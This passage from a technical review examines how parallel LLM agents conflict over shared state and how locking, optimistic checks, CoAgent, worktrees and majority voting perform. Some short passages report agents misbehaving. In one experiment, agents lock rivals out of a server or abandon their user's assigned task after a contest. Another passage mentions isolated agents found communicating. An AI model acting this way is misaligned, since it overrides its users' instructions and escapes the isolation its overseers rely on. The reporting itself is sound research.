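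The fourth view is that existing tools, such as branches and automatic tests in software engineering or consistency protocols in distributed systems, already handle the problem. Yang and colleagues consider these tools valuable starting points, but argue that agents still lack a clear way to use them to isolate their work, check it for conflicts and undo it. CAID gives the fourth view some support because it isolates agents with an existing git feature, worktrees, which are separate working copies of a repository.

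### What failure counts can and cannot show

Yang and colleagues also use failure counts to argue that conflicts are common. This evidence is much weaker, because they assign the causes themselves.

One of their figures, that 36.9% of failures fall under "inter-agent misalignment", comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The paper classifies failures using MAST, which the team developed with six human annotators from runs of seven multi-agent frameworks. None of MAST's 14 failure types is named for concurrency. In the current version, the types under inter-agent misalignment add up to about 32%. Of this, 13.2 percentage points are cases in which an agent's action does not match its own reasoning, which can happen without any other agent changing anything.

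The remaining 19 points or so could include conflicts. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a later classification, the systems behind MAST shared an orchestrator and a workspace, so their agents had something to conflict over. But agents can share a workspace without using it simultaneously. Lyu and colleagues list MetaGPT, one of the seven frameworks, among systems that run one agent at a time. When agents take turns, their writes cannot collide, although an agent can still rely on something it read several turns ago that has since changed.

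*ToMAS* (2026), a proposed test of how well agents model one another, instead attributes failures in the same category to agents that do not correctly track what other agents know or intend. A record of the conversation often fits both explanations. Suppose Agent C carries out the original version of a plan that Agent B has corrected. This is a concurrency failure if the correction arrived too late, but a reasoning failure if C received it and ignored it. Cemri and colleagues also warn that similar surface behaviour can have different causes.

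The other figures come from *Silo-Bench*, an experiment by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), three of whom also wrote the position paper. Between 2 and 100 agents each received part of a data set and had to work out a common answer, such as the largest number in the whole set. In 37.2% of the runs the researchers classified, agents submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others. In 29.9%, the agents ended with different answers. On one task, 100 agents gave 12 different answers, although 86 of them agreed.

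Yang and colleagues wrongly add these two percentages to conclude that 67.1% of failures involve concurrency. Both are percentages of all classified runs, including the 50.8% that succeeded, and the sum counts 67 runs twice because they had both problems. Counting each run once, 135 of about 300 runs, or 45%, had at least one of the problems. If all 135 failed, they make up about nine in ten failures, so the correct share may be higher than 67.1%.

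It is much less clear that these failures are conflicts. The agents in Silo-Bench worked in synchronized rounds, and what an agent wrote in one round became visible to the others at the start of the next. The original data never changed. This setup rules out the mechanism that the position paper emphasizes, in which one agent reasons so slowly that another can change things several times before it finishes.

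Yang and colleagues attribute the early submissions to a lack of synchronization barriers, which are rules that make each agent wait until all of them have reached a certain point. Such a rule would probably have helped the agent that answered after contacting only 28 of 100 others, but so would better judgement about when to stop. Liu and colleagues mostly blame poor reasoning when agents combine the information they receive. In 28.6% of the classified runs, agents had all the data they needed but still calculated the wrong answer.

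A more direct approach is to record which version of each value an agent reads. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports a stale-read rate of 90% for a workload in which a planner, an executor and a monitor, all running on GPT-4o, shared a workspace. The researchers ran each workload 100 times, but caution that the rate is specific to this arrangement and does not measure how common stale reads are in products people use.

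In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents programming projects with twenty subtasks. They assigned the subtasks in advance in one experiment and let the agents choose them in another. The teams that chose their own subtasks had conflicts over shared work, as the theory of distributed computing predicts. This comparison is better evidence about causes than labels on old conversations, although agents that choose their own tasks may also choose badly.

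The most convincing test is to run the same agents on the same tasks, once together and once one after another. If the failures persist when the agents take turns, simultaneous access did not cause them. Lyu and colleagues ran this test on ten pairs of tasks. When agents ran together without coordination, the result matched what they would produce one after another, in either order, in only 13% of trials. However, tasks in the original benchmarks never competed for the same objects, so the researchers had to construct a conflicting partner for each one by hand.

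## Which write restrictions prevent conflicts, and what do they cost?

A group of agents can avoid write conflicts by letting only one agent write, or it can let every agent write at any time and use software to merge the results. Several other restrictions fall between these extremes, most of them borrowed from databases and software engineering. A stricter rule doesn't always prevent more problems. For example, giving each agent its own files restricts agents more than locks do, but it doesn't prevent stale reads.

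### One writer, separate areas and append-only logs

The strictest rule is to run the agents one after another. The result is serializable by definition, but the agents lose the time they would save by working in parallel. In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) timed four agents at about 22 seconds when they took turns and 5 seconds when they worked at the same time.

A milder restriction lets all agents read at once but only one of them write. Lyu and colleagues point out that every conflict involves a write, so an agent that only reads cannot damage another agent's work. In the invoice example, all five agents could investigate while only Agent A edits the notes file. Neither B's finding nor D's would be lost, as long as A records both. But B and D may report something that A has changed since they read it, and everything they find has to pass through A's context.

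If several agents need to write, each can have its own area, such as a set of files or one server. The agents then don't wait for each other or overwrite each other's work. However, assigning the areas requires knowing in advance what each agent will need to change. Lyu and colleagues consider this often impossible, because agents develop their plans as they work. Separate areas also don't protect what agents read, which is how the canary deployment ended up with the faulty image.

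Lecture slides from a programming course, UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, give a test that takes reads into account. Let *R* be everything a task reads and *W* everything it writes. Tasks A and B are independent only if both of these hold:

*W*<sub>A</sub> ∩ (*R*<sub>B</sub> ∪ *W*<sub>B</sub>) = ∅

*W*<sub>B</sub> ∩ (*R*<sub>A</sub> ∪ *W*<sub>A</sub>) = ∅

Neither task may write anything that the other reads or writes. Suppose one agent changes a program's interface while another writes tests for it. They edit different files, but they break this rule because the second agent reads the interface that the first is changing. The slides recommend finishing the interface before starting the agents that depend on it. They also warn that two tasks can depend on the same unsettled design decision even if their files are different.

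The test works best when a task needs only a few known files. An agent that starts by searching the whole repository has read everything, so any write by another agent counts as a conflict.

In an append-only log, all agents can write to the same place, but they can only add entries. Letta's archive and message boards work this way. The drawback is that a lot of shared state needs a single current value. Khan gives the example of one agent recording that a project uses the database PostgreSQL and another recording that it uses DynamoDB. A log keeps both statements, so the reader has to work out which one is true. A log also doesn't help with a server's configuration, since the server can only run one.

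### Locks and optimistic checks

Databases usually protect reads as well as writes. Under two-phase locking, an agent must take a shared lock on anything it reads and an exclusive lock on anything it changes. Several agents can hold shared locks on the same file, but none of them can change it until the others release theirs. Each agent keeps all its locks until it finishes its task. These rules guarantee a serializable result.

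Locking makes agents wait a long time, which Yang and colleagues object to. Two agents can also block each other permanently, which database engineers call a deadlock. Suppose B and D both read the invoice notes, so each holds a shared lock on the file. Each then needs an exclusive lock to add its line, but can't get one until the other releases its shared lock. The software has to choose one agent, undo its changes and restart it. Agents are especially prone to deadlocks because they read so much at the beginning.

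Under optimistic concurrency control, each agent works on a private draft without locks. When the agent finishes, the software checks whether anything the agent read has changed since. If nothing has, the software publishes the draft. Otherwise, it discards the draft and the agent starts again. This also gives a serializable result, and it adds very little work when conflicts are rare. When conflicts are common, agents repeat a lot of compute-intensive reasoning, and some may never get their work accepted.

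A simple formula shows how quickly this becomes a problem. If each attempt fails with probability *c*, the probability of succeeding within *K* attempts is:

*P* = 1 − *c*<sup>*K*</sup>

In Khan's stress test, where all the agents wrote to the same piece of text, about 68% of attempts failed with four agents and 87% with sixteen. Given five attempts, an agent would succeed about 86% of the time in the small group but only half the time in the large one. To reach 95%, it would need 8 attempts in the small group and 22 in the large one. These estimates assume that failures are independent, but Khan expects real conflicts to come in bursts, in which case agents would need even more attempts.

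### Private copies and operations that commute

Git worktrees let agents work as programmers long have, on private copies of the same code that are merged later. Agents don't have to wait for each other, and none sees another's half-finished changes. Lyu and colleagues list Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, among the products that use this arrangement.

If two agents change the same lines, git reports a conflict and someone has to resolve it. If they change different lines, git normally combines the two versions without checking whether they fit together. The merge can therefore succeed even if one agent has renamed a function that the other still calls by its old name. UT Austin recommends rerunning the whole system's tests after every batch of merges. This would probably catch the renamed function, but only because the program fails visibly.

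A language model can also merge the changes. Lyu and colleagues doubt that this works well, because the model has to guess from the finished code why each agent wrote it that way. Khan tried it on 45 pairs of contradictory changes. When the same model merged the same pair twice, the two results differed considerably in two thirds of cases. Merging also took longer than rejecting one change and having the agent try again (a median of 4.4 seconds compared with 2.4). But Khan used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so current models may do much better.

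Private copies are impossible for some kinds of shared state, such as a live server cluster.

The loosest approach allows only operations that commute, meaning they give the same result in any order. Two agents can add 3 and 5 to a counter in either order and get the same total, but if one sets it to 3 and the other sets it to 5, the later write determines the value. Self-merging data types called CRDTs are built from commuting operations. Khan recommends them for contributions that only add something. Lyu and colleagues object that most of what a business does cannot be expressed this way.

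### How S-Bus tracks what agents read

An optimistic check requires a list of everything the agent has read, and agents don't normally keep one. S-Bus, the system that Khan built, compiles the list for them. It is a server that stores shared text in named pieces called shards, each with a version number. Agents read and write the shards through ordinary web requests, which works as follows:

1. An agent requests a shard. The server sends it and records the agent, the shard and the version in a log.
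2. The agent later tries to save a change to its own shard. The server looks up every other shard in that agent's log and compares the recorded version with the current one.
3. If any of them has changed, or if someone else has changed the agent's own shard, the server rejects the write.
4. The agent reads the new versions, revises its work and tries again.

Khan illustrates this with four agents repairing a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. Two of them read a shard that describes the database as PostgreSQL and start writing a migration script and tests. A third agent then changes the description to SQLite. Without the check, the first two would save work written for the wrong database, and nobody would see an error. S-Bus rejects both writes, and the agents correct them.

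In the overwrite test, four agents tried to change the same shard in each of ten rounds, so each run had 40 contributions. With the check, all 40 were accepted in each of 479 runs. Without it, each round kept only the last write, so 10 of the 40 survived in each of 480 runs. These numbers follow directly from the rules, and Khan presents them only as confirmation that the software works as designed. The check also raised the median run time from 38 seconds to 131.

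Another experiment better shows how often agents rely on outdated information. Four agents designed a data pipeline together. Each wrote its own part and read all four. Without the check, 590 of 639 writes came from agents that had read an outdated version of another part, partly because the experiment made all the agents write at the same time. With the check, the server accepted no such writes out of 638, and agents recovered from about 15 rejections per run.

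It's less clear that the check improves the finished work. Khan did not assess the quality of the pipeline designs. In a separate experiment, four agents worked on coding tasks, each with its own shard. A language model judged all 600 results coherent, whether or not the server had checked for stale reads.

The check can even do harm when all agents write to the same shard. The judge found contradictions in all 90 runs with the check and in 77 of 90 without it. Without the check, most of the competing proposals were overwritten. With it, the shard received every proposal, which plausibly preserved more of the contradictions between them. However, Khan has not compared this judge's verdicts on coherence with those of human readers.

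S-Bus also cannot detect outdated text that reaches an agent without being read through the server, for instance as part of its prompt. In one workload, about 74% of agents' references to shared text were to shards they had not requested in that step. Most of these were probably shards they had read earlier, which the server can still check because its log covers the whole session.

Khan also ran the same kind of workload on two standard databases, PostgreSQL and Redis, and both prevented conflicts as reliably as S-Bus. The main advantage of S-Bus is therefore convenience, since agents don't have to declare what they have read.

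### CoAgent's protocol

Locks and optimistic checks treat every change to something an agent has read as a conflict, even if the change is harmless. Unlike ordinary programs, language models can often identify which changes matter. CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues propose, therefore informs agents of changes and lets them decide what to repair.

Notifying every agent of every change isn't enough to prevent conflicts. Suppose *x* and *y* are both 8. Agent 1 has to set *x* to half of *y*, and Agent 2 has to set *y* to half of *x*. Both read 8 and write 4. Each then learns that the number it read has changed and corrects the one it wrote to 2, then to 1, and so on without end. Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have avoided this.

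CoAgent therefore fixes an order before the agents start. It then works like this:

1. **Order.** At launch, every agent receives a rank. The run has to end as if the agents had worked one after another in this order.
2. **Filtered reads.** When an agent reads something, it sees the writes of agents ranked before it, as far as they exist yet. It does not see the writes of agents ranked after it.
3. **Reversible writes.** A write takes effect immediately. Before making it, the tool saves whatever it would need to reverse it. A tool that deletes a database, for instance, first saves a copy of the contents.
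4. **Notices.** If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent adds a notice with the new value to the later agent's context. That agent decides whether the change affects its plan and repairs only the affected part. Notices never go in the other direction.
5. **Undoing and reordering.** Sometimes an earlier-ranked agent writes to an object after a later-ranked one has done so. CoAgent then undoes the later agent's write, applies the earlier one and puts the later one back on top. If the later write simply replaces the whole value, CoAgent leaves it in place, because it would have overwritten the earlier one anyway.
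6. **End.** The run is complete when no agent has anything left to write and all notices have been dealt with.

In the example with the two numbers, Agent 1 reads 8 and sets *x* to 4, regardless of what Agent 2 has already done to *y*. Agent 2 receives a notice, sets *y* to 2 and stops. The result is the same as if Agent 1 had finished before Agent 2 started.

Filtered reads are the hardest part to build, because the live system may already contain writes that the agent should not see. CoAgent keeps a copy of each file after every write and shows the agent the right one. It cannot copy a list of running programs, so it records the output of the listing command after every write. Neither method works for an arbitrary database query, so CoAgent undoes the later-ranked agents' writes, runs the query and notifies those agents, which decide whether to write again.

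Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, cannot be reversed. An agent has to wait to take such an action until all agents ranked before it have finished, so an agent near the end of the order may wait a long time to send one email.

Lyu and colleagues prove that the result is serializable if three assumptions hold:

- Every agent would succeed if it ran alone, and the tasks make sense in any order.
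- Agents act on shared state only through registered tools, which declare correctly what they read and write, and they take in every notice before they act again.
- An agent that receives a notice recognizes whether the change matters and repairs exactly what depended on it.

CoAgent can enforce most of the second assumption by giving agents no other tools. This restricts agents considerably, because many do nearly everything through a general command line, which keeps no record of what it reads or changes. A separate agent called the ToolSmith therefore writes the tools on request. It may inspect the target system but not change it. If it overlooks one of a tool's effects, CoAgent won't detect conflicts involving that effect.

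The ToolSmith built 25 tools across 71 server-repair tasks. An agent using them completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with a plain command line, and took about 20% less time. Lyu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the tools serving as a checklist of things that might be broken. The result suggests the restriction doesn't have to make agents less capable. The comparison didn't test whether the restriction prevents conflicts, because only one working agent ran at a time.

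The third assumption differs from the others because no software can enforce it. Locks provide a guarantee that doesn't depend on the agents' judgement, and CoAgent gives up that guarantee to run faster.

### Ten pairs of conflicting tasks

Lyu and colleagues compared CoAgent with the alternatives on the ten pairs of conflicting tasks for which uncoordinated agents produced a serializable result in only 13% of trials. Half of the pairs were office work and half were server repairs. Two agents running DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model, did each pair ten times under every method.

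Locks and optimistic retry both raised this share sharply, and CoAgent came within 5% of agents that took turns. The table also includes the canary case, one of the ten pairs.

| Method | Speed compared with taking turns | Tokens compared with taking turns | Time in the canary case | Canary correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 1× | 1× | 50.2 s | Yes |
| No coordination | about 1.5× | about 1× | 31.8 s | No |
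| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | higher, no average given | 53.1 s | Yes |
| Optimistic retry | 0.93× | 1.83× | 63.7 s | Yes |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | 32.8 s | Yes |

Locks saved almost no time because the agents deadlocked 0.81 times per trial on average. In the canary case, both agents began by reading widely, and soon each needed to change something the other had locked. The software cancelled the agent creating the canary, and that agent had to wait for the repair to finish before starting again.

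Optimistic retry was slower than taking turns. It discarded an agent's work 0.95 times per trial, and in the worst of the ten pairs it used 2.33 times the tokens. In the canary case, it threw away about 32 seconds of work because of one outdated value. With CoAgent, the agent received a notice that the image had changed, reread it and corrected that one setting. The repair took 6.4 seconds.

CoAgent failed in five of the 100 trials because an agent received a notice and wrongly decided it was irrelevant. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make this mistake less often, which seems likely but is untested. For now, a user has to decide whether finishing about 30% sooner is worth a 5% chance of a wrong result. It may well be for a text document, but probably isn't for a payment system.

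There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. The comparison used only two agents at a time, and CoAgent's developers built the versions of locking and optimistic retry that they tested. Every pair was designed to conflict, which is the worst case for both older methods. If agents rarely touch the same things, optimistic retry should hardly ever have to discard work, and its disadvantage would largely disappear. However, these tasks took about a minute, and a restart would waste much more work for agents that run for hours.

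### The C compiler project

Most people who run agents in parallel today use much simpler methods. In the best-known example, 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents claimed their own tasks in a code repository. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how they wrote a compiler for the programming language C. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has about 100,000 lines and can build a working version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

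The project combined two restrictions. Each agent worked in a container with its own copy of the repository, and it claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to a shared folder called `current_tasks`. When it had finished, it merged the other agents' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted the file. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini found that the agents could resolve them. This is some evidence against the view that models merge badly, although the agents had just written one side of each merge themselves and so knew the reasons for at least that side.

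The lock files worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could pick a different one. Later, each agent tried to get a different open-source program to compile. Then the agents moved on to the Linux kernel, which either compiles and runs or doesn't. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so the extra agents were no help.

The lock files couldn't prevent this because each one reserved only a task name, while the conflict was over code. Agents can claim tasks with different names and still end up fixing the same bug. A lock on the faulty code would have prevented the overwriting, but 15 of the 16 agents would have had to wait while one fixed it.

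Carlini solved the problem by changing the test. GCC, an established compiler, compiled most of the kernel's files, and the agents' compiler compiled the rest, chosen at random. If the kernel failed to run, the fault had to involve a file from the agents' compiler, and the agent could narrow it down by having GCC compile some of those files instead. Agents with different selections found different bugs and could work on them in parallel. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

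This division didn't restrict writing. The files belonged to the kernel, which the agents used only as test material, and every agent could still edit any part of the compiler. The agents stopped colliding because they had different problems to solve. The fix depended on having a trustworthy compiler to compare with, which most projects don't have. A team building something new would have to find another way to split one large failure into smaller ones.

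The agents also broke each other's work for reasons unrelated to simultaneous writing. Towards the end, new features often broke existing ones, so Carlini added automatic tests and stricter enforcement to keep changes from breaking working code.

### Rules that software enforces and rules that a prompt requests

Software can enforce a write restriction by refusing forbidden writes, or the restriction can be an instruction in a prompt or manual. An instruction is much easier to add, but an agent may forget or ignore it, and people may not notice. Current products use both methods.

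Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run a team of agents with a lead and several teammates. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, which describes this as an experimental feature, the software enforces several rules:

- Only one agent can claim a task, because the software locks a file while an agent makes its claim.
- No agent can claim a task until all the tasks it depends on are complete.
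- Users can add their own checks, called hooks, which can stop an agent from marking a task as complete.
- Users can limit which tools a teammate has, so they can create a reviewer that is unable to edit files.

None of this stops two teammates from editing the same file. Anthropic warns that if they do, they will overwrite each other's changes, and it advises users to give each teammate its own files. It recommends not using a team for work on a single file.

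Even the enforced rules depend partly on what agents do. Teammates sometimes fail to mark a task as complete, which blocks every task that depends on it. In planning mode, a teammate can only read until its plan is approved, but the software approves every plan automatically on arrival, without the lead looking at it, so approval doesn't check for conflicting plans.

Claude Code offers stronger protection in other modes. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* explains that ordinary subagents can each have their own git worktree, and that background sessions move into one before editing anything. The `/batch` command divides a large change among 5 to 30 subagents, which work in separate worktrees and propose their changes separately. Agent teams don't get worktrees, so users have to divide the files themselves.

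OpenAI has a beta feature that lets a model start its own subagents, up to three at a time by default. OpenAI advises developers to use a single agent when several would compete for the same resource or often write to shared state. All the agents have the same tools. They automatically receive instructions on how to start other agents and send messages, but these instructions include no rule about which agent may write what.

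OpenAI leaves such a rule to developers, who can still add one. When an agent calls one of the developer's own tools, the developer's application carries out the call, so it could check for conflicts and reject or delay a write. This would also be possible with S-Bus or an ordinary database behind the tool.

### Agents that avoid conflicts by not sharing

Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a fantasy game, and the agents had to organize themselves. The changes they proposed, called pull requests, became part of the game only when someone merged them.

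Anthropic measured the share of the pull requests that were merged and how much the agents worked on the same code. For the second measure, it calculated how much other agents had written of each file an agent had contributed to, giving more weight to files to which the agent had contributed more. A score of zero means that an agent worked only on files that no other agent touched.

In groups of 80, agents on Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and agents on Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they closed few of them. For both models, the share of pull requests that were merged fell steeply as the groups grew from 10 agents to 80. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly kept to their own files, although no software enforced this, and had low scores for shared code.

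A low conflict count doesn't show that these newer models coordinate well, because agents that stay in their own files can avoid overwriting each other and still produce parts that don't fit together. The agents on Sonnet 5 didn't stay in separate files and still got most of their changes merged, but all the games were bad, so it's hard to say whether this helped.

Anthropic also tried one prompt that told the agents which teams to form and another that appointed a chief executive who assigned the work. Neither made much difference. This is only one project, but it's a reason not to expect too much from rules that exist only in a prompt.

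### Three agents with incompatible orders

No write restriction helps if the agents' instructions contradict each other. Anthropic tested such a case with three agents that ran on the same model and shared a server. Each agent had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none of them knew about the others at first. Locks would only have made them take turns replacing each other's version. CoAgent's proof doesn't cover this case either, because it assumes the tasks make sense in any order.

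Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, for four hours each time, and sorted the results into four groups: one agent won by shutting the others out of the server, all but one gave up, all three agreed on a truce, or the conflict was still going on at the end.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In some of those truces, one agent had first shut the others out and then reversed this. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours.

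The agents sometimes reached a truce without following their orders. In several runs with Mythos 5, they held a contest to see which version of the program performed best, and the losers gave up the task their user had set them. In many other successful runs, the agents explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene.

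## Do agents given the same prompt produce independent results?

Suppose again that five agents investigate the failing invoice test on separate machines and all five blame the time limit. If their results are independent, this agreement is strong evidence that the time limit is the cause. But "independent" has two meanings, and whether the results are independent depends on which one is used.

On any single task, the agents are independent. If agents with a certain model and prompt get a task wrong 80% of the time, a second agent has an 80% chance of failing whether or not the first one failed, because nothing passes between them. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2026) likewise describes repeated sampling as the model generating each answer separately, for the same input and from the same probability distribution.

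Across many tasks, however, the agents' errors are correlated. The engineer doesn't know in advance whether this model usually gets the invoice test right. If one agent gets it wrong, the task is more likely to be a hard one for the model, so the next agent is more likely to get it wrong too. Similarly, if you pick a coin from a bag that contains some bent coins and toss it repeatedly, each toss is independent of the last, but a long run of heads suggests that the coin is bent, which makes another head more likely.

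If the engineer starts more agents, she therefore learns much more about what this model tends to conclude from this log than about whether that conclusion is true.

Even on a single task, agents are independent only if their runs are separate. Mehta (2026) points out in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* that runs stop being independent if their tools share something that changes, such as a database that earlier runs have modified. Anyone who relies on isolation has to check it, because the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents found communicating in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated.

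### Random sampling and temperature

Agents with the same prompt differ because a language model doesn't choose its next token directly. It calculates a score for every token it knows, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how much chance matters:

*P*<sub>i</sub> = *e*<sup>*z*<sub>i</sub>/*T*</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> *e*<sup>*z*<sub>j</sub>/*T*</sup>

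Here *z*<sub>i</sub> is the score of token i, and the sum covers all tokens. Suppose an agent has read the invoice log and is about to name a cause. Only two words are plausible, "timeout" with a score of 2 and "lock" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the agent writes "timeout" 73% of the time. This rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 62% at 2. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

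One different word can change the rest of a run, because it becomes part of the text the model continues from. An agent that has written "lock" will probably check the database's records next, while one that has written "timeout" may go straight to the settings. Mehta measured how soon repeated runs diverge when agents answer questions by searching a small set of articles. With Llama 3.1 70B, runs had taken different actions by their second step on about half of the questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, this happened on 4 to 6% of the questions.

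A higher temperature doesn't give an agent new knowledge, though. It also can't change which word is most likely, so an agent that leans towards the wrong cause at a temperature of 0.5 still leans towards it at 2. In a small test with 20 questions, Mehta raised the temperature from 0 to 0.7. The agents followed more varied sequences of actions, but the accuracy of the four main models changed by no more than two percentage points. An older model, GPT-4o, was nine points more accurate at 0 than at 0.7.

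People can also get less randomness than they asked for. At a temperature of 0.7, Gemini 3 Pro initially took identical actions in more than 99% of runs, because the service did not fully apply the setting. Mehta had to change a second setting before the runs varied.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical text

Agents given the same prompt often write different text even at temperature zero, where in theory their output should be identical. In Mehta's small test, which ran each question five times at temperature zero, Llama followed an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions per question and GPT-5 followed 1.4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the same sequence in all five runs of each question.

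Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the differences to rounding and to the number of people using the server:

1. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. If you add 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtract 10<sup>20</sup>, the computer returns 0, because it lost the 0.1 to rounding. If you do the subtraction first, it returns 0.1.
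2. A server processes requests from many users together, in batches. When traffic is heavy, the batches are larger.
3. The software divides long sums among the processor's cores, and it may divide them differently when the batch size changes. The order of the additions then changes, and so does the rounding.
4. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order. From then on, the agent continues from a different text.

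Other users' text never enters the agent's context. Only the amount of traffic affects it.

Thinking Machines Lab ran the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time. The company uses this to argue against another explanation many engineers had for the varying outputs, that the cores finish in an unpredictable order. Its solution is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *The Unseen Variable*, a blog post about this work, describes a test in which the company requested 1,000 answers from a large Qwen3 model at temperature zero. The standard software produced 80 different texts, and the new software produced one.

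This consistency slows inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version and about 34% on average for LMSYS's own.

Repeatable text is useful for debugging, but it makes extra agents worthless as a check because they only repeat the first one's output. Rounding differences help little, since they change the text only where the model's top choices for the next token were almost equally likely. They are a poor substitute for random sampling, let alone for a second opinion.

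### Measuring error correlation

Let *p* be the failure rate on one task, meaning the share of runs with a given model and prompt that would get it wrong. It is high for some tasks and low for others. Let ε be the average of *p* over all tasks. The error correlation is:

ρ = Var(*p*) / (ε(1 − ε))

Var(*p*) is the variance of the failure rate, or the average squared difference between *p* and ε. ρ is 0 if every task has the same failure rate, and 1 if the agents all succeed on some tasks and all fail on the others. Agents that write identical text therefore have a ρ of 1.

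The formula comes from comparing how often two agents fail together with how often they would by chance. On a task with failure rate *p*, both fail with probability *p*<sup>2</sup>. Averaged over all tasks, this equals ε<sup>2</sup> + Var(*p*), where ε is the average failure rate. If one agent's failure did not change the probability that the other failed, the average would be only ε<sup>2</sup>. The variance is therefore the additional probability of a joint failure, and dividing it by its largest possible value, ε(1 − ε), gives a number between 0 and 1.

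The effective sample size converts ρ into a number of agents. For *n* agents on the same task, it is:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Suppose you want to estimate how often a model fails in general, and you send *n* agents to one randomly chosen task. The share of them that fail is an estimate of ε, but it is only as precise as one from *n*<sub>eff</sub> agents with independent errors. As you add agents, this effective sample size approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. With a ρ of 0.5, even a thousand agents give a less precise estimate than two independent agents would. To get a better estimate, you would have to give the agents more tasks.

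### Fifteen agents and a majority vote

Suppose 80% of tasks are easy for a certain agent, which gets them right with probability 0.9. The other 20% are hard, and it gets them right with probability 0.2. One agent then scores:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

The average failure rate ε is 0.24. The failure rate is 0.1 on easy tasks and 0.8 on hard ones, so its variance is:

0.8 × (0.1 − 0.24)<sup>2</sup> + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.24)<sup>2</sup> = 0.0784

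Dividing this by 0.24 × 0.76 gives a ρ of about 0.43. If one agent fails, the probability that a second one fails on the same task rises from 24% to 57%.

Suppose several agents attempt each task and the majority decides. The table compares the result with what you would expect if errors were independent across tasks.

| Agents | Majority right if errors were independent | Majority actually right | Effective sample size |
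|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 76% | 1 |
| 3 | 85% | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 91% | 80% | 1.8 |
| 15 | 99% | 80% | 2.1 |

A majority vote of fifteen agents is almost always right on the easy tasks but right on only 0.4% of the hard ones, where a single agent would succeed a fifth of the time. Voting makes the agents' usual answer more likely to win, whether or not it is correct, so accuracy approaches the share of tasks that are easy as agents are added. Three agents achieve almost all of the gain, and fifteen score slightly lower than five.

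Wang, Zhang and Wang found much the same with real models. They tested four fairly small models on seven collections of questions, with up to 128 answers per question. On most questions, the vote was always right or always wrong, or it moved towards one of these as they added answers. Adding answers still helped overall, because the gains on questions where the vote moved towards the right answer outweighed the losses where it moved away. But the best single number of answers to use for every question in a collection was at least twice the average number each question needed.

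The effective sample size of 2.1 measures the precision of an average. It doesn't predict how well the vote performs, because the vote's accuracy can be quite different on sets of tasks with the same ε and ρ. For example, in another set of tasks, the agents could always succeed or fail together on 43% of tasks, failing on 24% of these. On the remaining 57%, each agent could fail 24% of the time, independently of the others. The average failure rate, ρ and effective sample size would be the same as before, but a majority of fifteen agents would be right on 89% of tasks instead of 80%.

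In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) prove the general result. As the number of agents grows, the failure rate of a majority vote approaches the share of tasks on which each agent fails more than half the time, with each task on which they fail exactly half the time counting as half a task. So to predict how much a vote will help, you need to know how the failure rates are distributed, and you can't work that out from ρ alone. The value of ρ can also vary a lot between kinds of work. For a small model doing arithmetic, they use an illustrative value of 0.12, roughly what they saw in a pilot experiment. Fifteen such agents would have an effective sample size of about 5.6.

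All this assumes that agents with the wrong answer can outvote those with the right one. If the wrong answers all differ, the right answer may still be the most common, even on a hard task. The invoice case is dangerous because the log leads agents toward one particular wrong answer.

Running several agents is also more useful when their answers can be checked reliably. If the engineer can test every proposed repair, she needs only one right answer among the fifteen. In the worked example, at least one agent is right on 99% of tasks, including most of the hard ones. The same fifteen agents are thus good at finding a right answer, even though they are poor at choosing one by vote, as long as the model sometimes gets the task right.

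### What it means when every agent agrees

Unanimous agreement is better evidence than a bare majority, but correlated errors weaken it a lot. Suppose five agents with the success rates above all name the same cause, and only one wrong answer is plausible. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on fewer than 0.1% of tasks, and the probability that the cause is right would be 99.7%. In fact, all five are wrong on 6.6% of tasks, so the probability is about 88%.

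Mehta measured the value of agreement with 200 questions that require facts from more than one article. Each of four models answered every question ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs. The figures below are Mehta's results, except for the third column, which is calculated from the score of a single run.

| Model | One run | Vote of three if errors were independent | Vote of three | Vote of ten |
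|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 91% | 82.2% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 89% | 80.1% | 80.5% |
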